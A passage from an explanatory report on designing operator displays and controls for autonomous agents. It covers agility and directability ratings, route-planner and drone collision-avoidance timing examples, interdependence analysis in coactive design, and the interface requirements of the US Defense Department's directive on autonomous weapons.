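Military researchers on command and control use "agility" more broadly. Alberts (2014), in *Agility Quotient (AQ)*, defines it as the capability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances, and lists six qualities that enable it, including flexibility, resilience and adaptiveness. Only one of the six, responsiveness, is specifically about time pressure. "Resilience" also has several meanings, which Woods (2015) sorts into four groups. One treats resilience as a synonym for robustness, and another treats it as the opposite of brittleness, which is how Hooper and colleagues think of agility. Developers and designers can avoid most of this confusion by naming the change and the deadline, as in "finds a new route within two seconds of learning that a road has closed".

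### Five levels and a time test

The levels of agility are:

- None: the agent cannot respond to a change, or can do so only by restarting from scratch without using what it already has.
- Minimal: someone can reconfigure the agent to handle very specific changes, but otherwise it behaves like an agent rated None.
- Limited: the agent can respond to very specific changes as it stands.
- Moderate: the agent can generally respond to changes, but there are situations in which it cannot respond to those same changes.
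- High: the agent handles changes consistently in most situations.

A truck that drives round barriers by day but cannot detect them at night would be Moderate, for example.

The definition of agility depends on time, but the descriptions of the levels do not mention it. They describe how many kinds of change the agent can handle and how consistently. Two agents could both handle nearly every change, one in a tenth of a second and the other in a minute, and a developer who read only the descriptions would rate both High. The response time therefore belongs next to the rating, along with a test of whether it is short enough:

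sensing time + computing time + acting time ≤ time available

Sensing time runs from the change until the agent has the data, computing time from then until it has a new plan, and acting time from then until the plan takes effect. The time available ends at the last moment when a response would still work, which is usually before the harm occurs.

Suppose a bridge closes when a truck is 60 seconds from the last turning before it. If the report takes 10 seconds to arrive, the new route takes 5 seconds to compute and the truck takes 5 seconds to slow down, the total is 20 seconds and the truck makes the turning with 40 seconds to spare. If an operator also has to notice and approve the new route, and takes 50 seconds, the total is 70 seconds and the truck misses the turning, even though the software is just as fast.

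### The planner that stored every route

A small map shows what the two versions of the route planner can do. The truck starts at S and has to reach T, and it can pass through junctions A and B. All roads run in both directions, and the numbers are driving times in minutes. (The planner described by Hooper and colleagues measures distance, but the method is the same.)

| Road | S–A | A–T | S–B | B–T | A–B |
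|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

The first version uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. It works outwards from the start, always continuing from the unexplored junction it can reach soonest. From S, it reaches A in 4 minutes and B in 6. It continues from A, which shortens the time to B to 5 minutes and reaches T in 9. It then continues from B, but reaching T that way would take 13 minutes in total, so the fastest route is S–A–T, at 9 minutes.

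When it starts up, the planner does this for all six pairs of places on the map and stores the results, so any later request is a quick lookup. But it doesn't update the stored routes when a road closes. If A–T is blocked, three of the six routes are wrong (those from S, A and B to T), and the planner will keep sending trucks to A and onto the blocked road.

The planner can correct this only by rebuilding the table. On a real map with, say, 10,000 junctions, it has to run the algorithm 10,000 times, once from each junction. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, the rebuild takes 100 seconds. A truck that was 60 seconds from A when the news arrived would be 40 seconds past it when the new route was ready, and would need another 40 seconds to drive back. Running the algorithm once, from the truck's position, would have taken about a hundredth of a second.

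Adding a symbol for blocked roads to this version's map would mislead operators, who would assume that the planner avoided the roads they had marked.

### The planner that computes routes on demand

In the second version, the developers replace the stored table with a search that runs whenever someone requests a route. They use A*, which works like Dijkstra's algorithm but adds an optimistic estimate of the time remaining from each junction, such as the straight-line distance at top speed. Suppose the estimate is 4 minutes from A and 4.5 from B. The search goes to A first and from there finds T at 9 minutes. Any route through B would take at least 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 minutes, so the search stops without exploring further from B. This method guarantees the fastest route as long as the estimates are never too high.

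When a road is blocked, the planner removes it from the list of roads it can use. To add stops, it solves each leg of the journey in turn and joins them together. On the small map, it gives these results:

| Request | Route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | S–A–T | 9 |
| A–T blocked | S–A–B–T | 13 |
| A–T blocked and A–B excluded | S–B–T | 14 |
| Visit B on the way | S–A–B–A–T | 11 |

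The improvement comes from computing routes on demand instead of in advance, as Hooper and colleagues also say. A* is not essential to it. Dijkstra's algorithm, run once for each request with the blocked road removed, would find routes just as short, though A* usually examines fewer junctions on a large map and finishes sooner. A designer who assumes that A* makes a planner agile could be misled, because a developer could use A* to fill a table at start-up, and that planner would be as rigid as the original. Instead of asking which algorithm the agent uses, it is more useful to ask when it calculates its plan and what it can take into account at that moment.

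The planner needed the new search only for the blocked roads, not for the extra stop. The original table already held the best routes from S to B (5 minutes) and from B to T (6 minutes), and joining them gives the same 11-minute route. If the designers had asked only for stops, the developers could have added them to the first version and kept its instant lookups. Developers could not tell from a request to "raise agility and directability" whether they needed the new search.

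Hooper and colleagues rate the two versions as follows:

| Descriptor | Stored routes | Routes on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | None | Limited |
| Directability | None | Complete for places to visit, Limited for roads to avoid |
| Observability | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transparency | Complete | Complete |

Observability and transparency stay the same, so this planner avoids the trade-off between descriptors that Hooper and colleagues say is common.

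The agility rating is debatable, since each A* search also starts from scratch and the definition of None includes agents that have to restart. Hooper and colleagues presumably allow the rating because the planner keeps running and reuses its map. The more important difference for the operator is that one restart takes 100 seconds and the other takes a fraction of a second.

### Controls for the new planner

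Each new capability needs a control, and the most obvious control lets the operator mark a road as unavailable. The designer should provide two versions, a closure and an exclusion. A closure records a fact about the road and applies to every vehicle until someone reports the road open. The operator uses an exclusion as an instruction for one trip, perhaps to keep a truck out of sight. The planner avoids the road in both cases, but if the interface stores them the same way, the next operator may find A–B marked "closed" when nothing is wrong with it.

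The operator can also now make a request that no route can satisfy. If A–T and B–T are both unavailable, no road leads to T. The interface should list the closures and exclusions responsible, so that the operator can see whether dropping one of their own exclusions would open a route.

Slow roads show why the agility rating is only Limited. Hooper and colleagues mention them among the events that the first version could not handle, but the second version, as they describe it, only removes roads. If traffic raises the time on A–T from 5 minutes to 7, the direct route takes 11 minutes. An operator who excludes A–T to avoid the traffic gets the 13-minute route, which is 2 minutes slower. If the operator could enter a delay instead, the planner could keep using A–T until it took more than 9 minutes.

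The operator needs to be able to add, reorder and delete stops in a list, because the planner visits places in the order it receives them. The interface should also explain any route that looks like a mistake. The truck that has to visit B drives to A, then to B, and back through A to reach T. There is a direct road from B to T, so an operator may well assume that the planner has failed. A short note such as "Returning through A takes 6 minutes, and the direct road takes 8" would prevent that.

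The note also helps an operator who has a reason to object to the route. A long convoy, for example, may be unable to turn round at B. It could instead take S–B–A–T, which visits B without repeating any road and takes 12 minutes, one more than the planner's choice. The operator can get this route by excluding S–A for the trip, but has to work out that exclusion without help. A "do not double back" button would be easier to use but harder to build, because the planner solves each leg separately and the rule applies to the whole journey.

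### Showing that a plan has changed, and why

An agile agent can change its plan while the operator is looking elsewhere, and people are surprisingly bad at noticing such changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* reports considerable change blindness in a naval command task, although the display had only eight objects of interest.

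The operator therefore needs an alert when a plan changes significantly, and a record of the reason. For the truck, the alert might read: "Truck 2 rerouted through B at 14:05. A–T closed (bridge sensor). Arrival 4 minutes later." Without the reason, an operator who looks back and finds the truck heading for B cannot tell whether a road has closed, a colleague has added a stop or the planner has gone wrong. The record should keep both the old and new plans so the operator can check whether the change was sensible.

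A record of changes may not be enough on its own. In simple monitoring tasks, people found changes faster and more reliably with a sortable table of recent changes linked to the map. But when Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues tested the tool in an air-warfare simulation where participants also had to defend their ship, it left them more vulnerable to error (*Supporting dynamic change detection*). A busy operator has little attention for a second list, so it seems safer to mark the change on the vehicle's own symbol and keep the table for answering questions later.

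Too many alerts also cause problems. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied operators supervising a network of unmanned vehicles whose software replanned at different rates. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that, in this earlier study, more frequent prompts to consider a new plan increased workload and lowered performance. Performance was poor when operators disagreed with the software about when to accept a prompt.

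In the follow-up experiment, operators could adjust the rate themselves, and most did. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that operators managed their workload successfully this way. But the initial rate influenced the rates they chose later, and higher initial rates still led to significantly lower performance. Designers should therefore give operators this control but set a modest default, since many operators will not move far from it.

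Rapid changes can make the agent's advice both worse and harder to follow. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional drone pilots videos of two systems for keeping aircraft apart. One marked the headings to avoid and updated them every second. The other used A* to propose a complete route, which stayed the same as long as both aircraft kept roughly to their agreed paths.

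In the videos of the first system, the drone turned away from the other aircraft, turned back as soon as the marked headings allowed, and then had to turn away again. In one encounter it flew alongside the other aircraft and never got past it. Eight of the nine pilots preferred the stable routes, and the ninth had no preference. Pilots found the constant updates busy and distracting, but they identified the paths the aircraft had flown about equally well with both systems (78% correct with the first and 81% with the second).

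The study does not isolate the effect of stability, because the route system also used the other aircraft's intended route, which the heading system lacked. The pilots only watched, and some said they would have turned the other way. Stroeve and colleagues tested only two encounters, and they expect the heading system to do better in some others. Still, the result shows why the definition of agility requires an effective response as well as a quick one.

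Developers can reduce this kind of switching by requiring a minimum benefit before the agent changes its plan. Suppose the truck's planner receives live traffic data, and the time on A–T varies between 8.5 and 9.5 minutes. The detour through B takes 9 minutes from A, so a planner that always picks the quickest road will keep switching routes as the truck approaches A. If a switch must save at least a minute, the planner will keep its current route and lose half a minute at most.

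That rule makes the planner a little harder to observe. Two trucks can approach A in identical traffic and take different roads because they started with different plans. The sense-and-avoid agent's trajectories also depend on earlier inputs. The interface can compensate by showing a message such as "Kept current route: alternative saves only 0.5 minutes".

### When the agent has to act before the operator can

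Some changes leave no time for an operator to respond to an alert. Suppose two aircraft are 5 kilometres apart and approaching head-on at a combined speed of 250 metres per second. They will meet in 5,000 ÷ 250 = 20 seconds.

The time available is much shorter than that, because an aircraft needs time to move out of the way. In a gentle turn with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it moves about ½ × 3 × t² metres sideways in t seconds. It needs about 14 seconds to be 300 metres to the side when the other aircraft passes, so the turn must begin within 6 seconds.

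A pilot on board would probably miss that deadline. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives typical times for a pilot facing a possible collision:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Become aware of the collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 |
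| Aircraft begins to respond | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 |

After 12.5 seconds, the aircraft has 7.5 seconds left and can move only about 85 metres sideways. The figures, originally from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center, are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of two to change the conclusion.

A remote pilot cannot look out of the window. NASA (2016) describes the task as detecting the conflict on a traffic display, working out a manoeuvre and uploading it to the aircraft. Stroeve and colleagues cite simulations in which pilots took an average of about 17 seconds to respond to guidance, including time to coordinate with air traffic control. Pilots would probably respond faster to a last-moment warning, because it comes later than that guidance and they can skip the coordination in an emergency, but they would still have to cut 11 seconds from that average.

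Software can save the operator time by preparing the manoeuvre. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting for the Airborne Collision Avoidance*, had 16 military drone pilots fly a simulated aircraft whose control station automatically loaded the recommended heading or altitude. The pilot only had to review it and click "Send". The rules allowed 5 seconds for the first collision warning and 2.5 seconds for each later one.

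In the 20-second example, a pilot who took the full 5 seconds, in an aircraft that took 2 seconds to respond, would start the turn a second late. Any delay in detecting the other aircraft or sending the command would add to that. An agent that took 1 second to detect the conflict, half a second to choose a turn and 2 seconds to begin it would need 3.5 seconds and meet the deadline.

Most of the pilots accepted the automatic loading but resisted letting the aircraft carry out the manoeuvre by itself. They wanted to keep the authority to prevent an undesirable response. Some would accept automatic execution in certain circumstances if the pilot in command had approved it first. This condition is reasonable, but with 6 seconds available, the pilot has to give that approval before the conflict begins.

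The operator can set limits before the flight, such as minimum and maximum heights, areas the aircraft must not enter and the sharpest turn it may make. This is still directability, because the operator decides in advance what the agent may do. During the manoeuvre, the display should show what the aircraft is doing and which limit, if any, is restricting it. It should not prompt the operator for a decision they have no time to make.

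Limits that look cautious can make a conflict impossible to resolve. If the operator halves the permitted sideways acceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared, perhaps to protect delicate cargo, moving 300 metres sideways takes 20 seconds, so the aircraft would have to start turning as soon as it detected the other one. The interface could run this calculation before take-off and warn that the turn limit is too strict for a sensor with a range of 5 kilometres.

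With a longer-range sensor, the decision can return to the operator. At the same closing speed, an aircraft that detects traffic 20 kilometres away has 80 seconds and can begin its turn as late as 66 seconds after detection. A remote pilot who needs 17 seconds then has time to compare two manoeuvres and choose one, and the agent is ready to act if the pilot does not answer.

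## From ratings to displays and controls: deciding how much of each descriptor a task needs

A directability rating of Limited describes how much an operator can change, but not whether the task needs more. Hooper and colleagues offer no method for determining how much a task needs. In their route planner example, the designers ask for Limited or Moderate directability without showing how they chose those levels.

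Extra capability costs money and does not always help, so a team has reason not to ask for the top level of every descriptor by default. The Air Force's additional state diagrams gave operators no measurable benefit, and a few adjustable settings on a sense-and-avoid agent can leave testers with nearly 2,000 configurations to check.

### A method that aims for enough

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a design method that starts from the task. Designers identify what the people and machines who share the task need from each other, then derive the displays and controls from those needs.

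Johnson and colleagues call these relationships interdependence. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the task cannot go ahead unless they are met. A robot that cannot open a door needs someone to open it. Others are soft, meaning the robot could manage alone but the team does better if somebody helps, perhaps only by mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies. A designer who lists only what an agent cannot do will miss the soft dependencies.

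To support these relationships, team members need three things from each other:

- Observability: each member lets the others see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each member acts predictably enough for the others to rely on it when they plan.
- Directability: each member can influence the others and accept their influence, through commands or through something milder, such as a warning.

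All three apply in both directions, so a robot that works beside people also has to observe them, but Hooper and colleagues rate only the agent.

A team cannot copy ratings directly from one scheme to the other, even where the words match. Coactive design has no separate heading for transparency. Johnson and colleagues discuss a field study in which scientists struggled to understand why a robot had made certain decisions. They class this as a problem of predictability, while Hooper and colleagues would class it as one of transparency. Coactive design has no heading for agility either, though a team can list the ability to cope with a particular change among the abilities a task requires.

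Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships they have chosen to support, rather than to maximise any of them. They point out that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### Interdependence analysis, step by step

Designers choose which relationships to support by filling in an interdependence analysis table. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate it on a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could drive and avoid obstacles by itself, but when it could not tell whether an obstacle was passable, it sent a person a question such as "Can I drive through?"

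The analysis has five steps:

1. Break the task down into subtasks. Driving to a destination includes dealing with obstacles on the way.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. To deal with an obstacle, somebody has to sense it, judge whether it is passable, and steer through or round it.
3. List who could do the work. Each alternative has one performer and one or more supporting team members. Here the robot could perform with a person's support, or a person could drive with the robot's support.
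4. Assess everyone's capacity with a colour.
5. Choose which relationships to support, and work out who must see, predict or direct what.

The colours have different meanings for the performer and for a supporting team member:

| Colour | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
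| Orange | Can do part of it, but needs help | Has to help, or the work will fail |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A simplified table for Fong's robot might have three rows:

| Capacity | Robot as performer | Person in support |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow |
| Steer through or round it | Green | Red |

The yellow pair marks where help would be useful, and the requirements follow from it. The robot has to send a view of the obstacle so that the person can judge it (observability). The person has to be able to use that judgement to change where the robot drives (directability). The person also has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it goes ahead (predictability).

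Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. For this subtask, the person did not need a joystick, a map of the robot's sensor readings or an account of its reasoning.

After building something like this, designers have to check what else it has changed. A robot that stops to ask a question arrives later, and whoever is waiting for it may need to know why. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat the analysis as a cycle and update the table as the design develops. For example, a remote operator's rating for recognising an object might change from red to green once the robot has a camera link.

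### Putting numbers on "enough"

The table shows what kind of information and control the operator needs, but not how much. A team has to calculate those amounts separately, such as how long Fong's robot should wait for an answer and how often it should ask.

Suppose one operator supervises ten robots that carry supplies over rough ground. Each robot meets 30 obstacles an hour and reports high uncertainty about six of them. If the operator takes 20 seconds to look at a picture and respond, requests about those six take 2 minutes an hour for each robot, or 20 minutes for all ten. Requests about every obstacle would take 100 minutes per hour, so the robots have to limit requests to the uncertain cases. This works only if their uncertainty estimates are accurate.

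The operator's 20 seconds also affect how far the sensors need to reach. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second, detects an obstacle 15 metres ahead and needs 3 metres to stop has 12 seconds before it must brake, so it will usually have to stop and wait for the answer. If that delay does not matter, the existing sensor is good enough. Otherwise, the robot needs to detect obstacles at least 23 metres away, which gives it 20 seconds of driving and 3 metres to stop.

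### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues tried their method in a competition. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013 to encourage work on robots for disaster response, and 26 teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot through three tasks:

- walking through mud, over hills and across debris
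- picking up a hose, attaching it to a tap and opening a valve
- getting into a car, driving it along a road with obstacles and getting out.

Teams attempted five versions of each task and had up to 30 minutes for each attempt. They did not know the details in advance, and every signal took at least half a second to arrive. DARPA also limited how much data they could send, to encourage autonomy. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved.

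For picking up the hose, the analysis led the team to treat three capacities differently:

- Taking steps: the operator could do little to help the robot balance with a half-second delay, so the team put much of its effort into making the walking software reliable.
- Recognising the hose: this was easy for the operator, so the team did not write software for it.
- Positioning the hand: neither the robot nor the operator was completely reliable, so the team let either of them do it and let each help the other.

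The robot still needed the hose's location, so the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. Whenever the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one. The operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. A virtual arm also showed where the robot's arm would go and turned from green to red if the robot could not reach that position.

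The team improved its automation by going through the cycle several times. It first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it from start to finish. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each movement and play the script one step at a time. But if a step failed, the operator still had to abandon the script and make a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps.

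In the five hose runs of the competition, the operator used an average of ten scripts per run. Half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run to check progress and made about seven corrections. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight by retrying, adjusting or using another approach.

Recovery mattered because failures accumulate. If each script has an 8 in 50 chance of failing, independently of the others, ten scripts in a row will all succeed only about one time in six, so most runs would have failed without a way to recover.

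The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. The operator moved the robot's joints individually for the other 1%, but without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who removed rarely used controls would probably have removed individual joint control.

### What one team's win can show

The IHMC team won with 52 out of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came third with 34.

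The records of the hose runs are good evidence that the operator needed these controls. The win is much weaker evidence for interdependence analysis, the method that led to them, because the teams also differed in their engineers, walking software and experience, and nobody ran a version of the IHMC system designed without it. The top two teams' robots each fell 12 times, which fits Johnson and colleagues' view that their system's strength was recovering from problems, but the runner-up could have lost points for unrelated reasons.

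Johnson and colleagues developed the method they were assessing. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it, but argue that its advantage is making the process repeatable. To test this claim, researchers could give several teams the same robot and have only half of the teams use the tables.

The interface also suited an operator with a single robot. Nine pauses and seven corrections in a run of at most 30 minutes amount to about one intervention every two minutes. With six such robots, the operator would have to intervene about every 20 seconds. A team applying the same analysis to more robots should reach a different design, because the operator would have less attention to give each one.

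The method has remained in use for humanoid robots. The 2026 thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* reports that the IHMC team used it again for its operator interface in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. The thesis's own interfaces, which expert operators use to create and supervise a robot's behaviour, are also based on the method.

### A robot in a Marine Corps fire team

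Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, applied the method to a planned US Marine Corps reconnaissance system of Marines, drones and ground robots. He examined six ways of combining them, from Marines alone to all three together, and produced a list of design requirements. He considered the method because Matthew Johnson, its main developer, had received acclaim for the robotics competitions, so the Marine Corps's interest is not independent evidence that the method works.

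By the following year, the new plan was to replace one member of a four-person fire team, the automatic rifleman, with a ground robot. Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, analysed what such a team would need when it met an enemy. They turned Marine Corps doctrine into a decision tree and made an interdependence table for each decision and action.

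Every table has three alternatives, with the robot, the team leader or another Marine as the performer. Which of them sees the enemy first determines who has to inform whom. The robot has to alert three people if it sees the enemy first, and has to pick up the warning if a Marine does.

The first question in the tree is whether the contact is an ambush, because that is the most dangerous case. If the enemy is less than 50 metres away, doctrine requires the team to attack immediately, without an order. If the enemy is further away, the team returns fire and takes cover, and the leader then decides whether to attack or withdraw.

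Wilcox and Chenoweth observe that within 50 metres nobody will have time to help the robot decide and that it will get no second attempt. The leader therefore can't direct it, and the Marines have to know beforehand what it will do. Beyond that distance, the leader needs a quick way to tell it whether to attack or withdraw. In both cases, the robot needs the Marines' locations, which the analysis lists as a requirement for recognising enemy contact.

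This example shows why a team should add time limits to the original table, which has no place for them. A supporting team member may be rated yellow, meaning they can make a decision more reliable, but their help has no value if it takes ten seconds and the decision is due in two. The time test for agility applies to human help as well as to software.

Wilcox and Chenoweth assumed some capabilities beyond what robots could do in 2017, and used a well-trained human team as the standard for comparison. Their colours are therefore judgements about a hypothetical robot. These judgements can guide decisions about which capabilities to develop, but designers would have to reassess them with a real robot before using them to design its controls.

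### Finding out what operators need

Designers will not find every need for their table in doctrine or a task description. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, describe how to get the rest from experienced operators. They wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, with a coauthor from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

In the first stage, the team interviews at least three to five people in each role for about 90 minutes. One of the most productive questions is what information they would want from the automation while it works. The team then sorts the answers under ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability and adaptability, and turns the answers into requirements.

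In interviews about an Army planning tool, one person wanted to be able to override the software's analysis because a dry creek bed might become impassable after three days of rain. A designer can use this remark to identify a decision (whether to use the route), information the software may lack (recent rainfall) and the control the operator needs (a way to rule the creek bed out).

The team can also start from a general requirement, such as that operators should be able to redirect the automation's tasks, and make it specific. For an automated telescope, McDermott and colleagues require that the operator be able to change the scan pattern and to intervene if the software starts to close the dome. The second requirement would be easier to test with a time limit. If the dome takes 60 seconds to close, the team could require the software to carry out the operator's command within 5 seconds,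 so that the dome is still mostly open.

The same themes can help a team assess a finished system. MITRE tried this in July 2017 on a later version of IMPACT, the control station based on plays. The assessment found both strengths and gaps:

| Theme | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A progress bar showed what the agent was working on after a play call | Some plays started automatically, and the operator had to investigate why |
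| Directability | The operator could quickly pause, cancel or start plays | Moving vehicles between plays was too slow and difficult |
| Adaptability | The software routed vehicles round newly restricted airspace | A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed |

Designers can act on these gaps more easily than on a rating because each gap concerns something an operator was trying to do. They still need to translate the gaps into the four descriptors. Hooper and colleagues would describe the missing reason for an automatic play as a lack of transparency, and the failure to respond to a broken sensor as a lack of agility.

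The evaluators first used a written questionnaire, but the answers became shorter and less useful as it went on. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviews instead, partly because the interviewer can ask what a suggested improvement would look like.

A team without time for interviews could start with a checklist. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb drawn from research on displays, human factors and computing. They cover how a team detects events, makes sense of them, adapts, considers other perspectives and coordinates. A checklist can remind designers of common needs, but it would not have identified one as specific as the creek bed.

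### Newer computational tools

Interdependence tables become harder to manage as a system grows. A task with 40 capacities and three performers needs 120 assessments of the performers alone, before anyone considers who could help them. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) criticises coactive design for being hard to scale to many people and machines, and for not explicitly representing coordination as work that takes time and attention.

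Their alternative, the Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit, represents a system as a network that links each function, such as planning a path, to the information it uses and produces. The network also includes the operator's tasks of monitoring the robot, anticipating its actions and redirecting it, which correspond to observability, predictability and directability.

The designer can then use modularity to measure how well a division of work fits the network. Modularity is higher when each agent's functions are closely connected to one another and only loosely connected to the other agent's. A higher value suggests that the agents will need less coordination.

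IJtsma and Hargis tried this on a ground robot for disaster response. The operator and robot could share three functions: locating the robot, locating obstacles and planning the path. The best available modularity, 0.082, came from having the operator either do all three or do the two locating functions and leave the planning to the robot. The worst, −0.163, came from having the operator plan the path while the robot did the other two.

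A colour table could easily make that worst division look attractive. If the robot's path planning is unreliable and the operator is good at it, the colours suggest that the operator should help, but they omit the constant updates about the robot's position and surroundings that the operator would need. The network shows this need before anyone builds a display.

The toolkit can also simulate how the work unfolds over time. A designer sets how recent each piece of information must be for a given purpose, and the simulation schedules an update whenever the information is too old. This could help answer questions such as how often an operator needs a new position report. However, the results depend on which functions the designer includes, and IJtsma and Hargis intend the tool for exploring ideas, not for validating a design.

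*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) describes joint activity graphs, another tool that researchers at IHMC have developed for use during a mission. A graph records a task's subtasks, the data that passes between them and the rule for combining their results. Agents use it to work out who is doing what and who needs which information. The researchers demonstrated it in games of capture the flag between teams of drones and ground robots. The games are better evidence about coordination between machines than about the displays that operators need.

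### A design record for one function

Most projects will not need a simulation for every function. A team can record the result of its analysis on one page that both developers and designers can use. The following record is for the supply robots described earlier.

At present, each robot decides by itself how to handle every obstacle. The display shows each robot's position, the word "driving" or "stopped", and the speed of each wheel. The operator can set a destination or order a stop.

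- Function: getting past an obstacle on the way to a destination.
- Operator: one trained person with ten robots, who takes about 20 seconds to answer a question.
- Conditions: daylight, rough open ground, deliveries that can wait a few minutes.
- Behaviour the operator can rely on: a robot that is unsure about an obstacle always stops and asks. (The taxonomy has no level for predictability, so the record states it as a rule.)

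| Operator decision | Information needed | Control needed | Current level | Required level | Change to agent or interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the robot drive through this? | A photo with a scale, and another on request | "Drive through" and "Go round" | Observability Minimal, directability None | Observability Limited, directability Complete | Agent: stop, send a photo and follow the answer. Interface: add a question panel |
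| What if nobody answers? (decided before the trip) | How long the delivery can wait | A time limit, then "Go round" or "Keep waiting" | Directability None | Directability Limited | Agent: store the choice as a setting. Interface: add it to the set-up screen |
| Should the robot give up a crossing? | Its tilt and progress, with the time of the report | "Stop" and "Back out" | Observability Minimal, directability Complete for stopping and None for backing out | Observability Limited, directability Complete for both | Agent: report tilt and add a way to back out. Interface: show both for the selected robot |
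| Does the robot keep misjudging one kind of obstacle? | Past photos with the robot's label ("grass", "rock") and what happened | "Always ask about this kind" | Transparency None, directability None | Transparency Limited, directability Complete | Agent: keep the photos and labels, and accept the new rule. Interface: add a history page |
| None, if the obstacle moves away | A note that the question has lapsed | None | Agility None | Agility Limited | Agent: keep checking while it waits, then drive on. Interface: close the question |
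| None about wheel speeds | None | None | Observability Complete | Observability None | Agent: no change. Interface: move the speeds to the engineers' log |

The team should fill in the columns from left to right. If it starts with the levels, it may ask for Complete observability and later discover that the operator needed only a photo. Developers and designers should fill in the last column together, since a short entry such as "add a way to back out" could take months. If an entry would take too much work, they can return to the first column and ask whether the operator could make a different decision, such as sending another robot to help.

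A required level can be lower than the current one, as with the wheel speeds. In that case, the designer only needs to change the main screen, not the agent.

The time limit in the second row comes from the earlier calculation. Ten robots sending six questions an hour each keep the operator busy a third of the time, so if the questions arrive at random, about one in three will have to wait while the operator finishes another. A 20-second limit would cut off many of these, while a 60-second limit leaves time for the operator to finish one or two other answers first.

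The first row also assumes that the operator can judge an obstacle from a photo better than the robot can. The team should test this before building anything. They could collect 50 photos of obstacles the robot was unsure about, find out which were passable, and show the photos to several operators. If the robot's best guess is right 35 times and the operators are right 45 times, the questions are probably worth the interruptions. If the operators are right only 36 times, the robot might as well decide for itself, and the team can drop the question panel.

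## Weapon systems: what the rules require operators to see and control, and what has gone wrong

The team behind the supply robots could decide how much the operator needed to see and control, but weapon designers have less freedom. In the United States, a Department of Defense directive sets minimum requirements for the interfaces of weapons with autonomous functions. Governments at the United Nations have argued for years about how much control people should keep over such weapons.

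### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and prioritise potential targets.

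The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a replacement for the directive by December 2026, but the directive's definitions are still in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for an update. A team that designs to the directive should check for a newer version before relying on the wording.

For both classes, the interface has to:

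- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform
- provide transparent feedback on system status
- provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

In the 2012 version (Department of Defense, 2012), feedback had to be "traceable" instead of "transparent", and there was no example about who performs which action. Other parts of the 2023 text also affect what operators can see and change. The table matches these duties to the four descriptors.

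| Duty | Closest descriptor | What the descriptor does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Be readily understandable to trained operators | None | Wording, layout and training |
| Make clear who performs which action | Observability, for what the system will soon do | The operator's share of the work |
| Give feedback on system status | Observability | Whether the status is correct |
| Provide procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Directability, for starting and stopping | Whether the procedures are clear |
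| Complete an engagement within the intended time and area, or else end it or ask the operator | Directability for setting the limits, agility for reacting when the system cannot meet them | Whether the limits are sensible |
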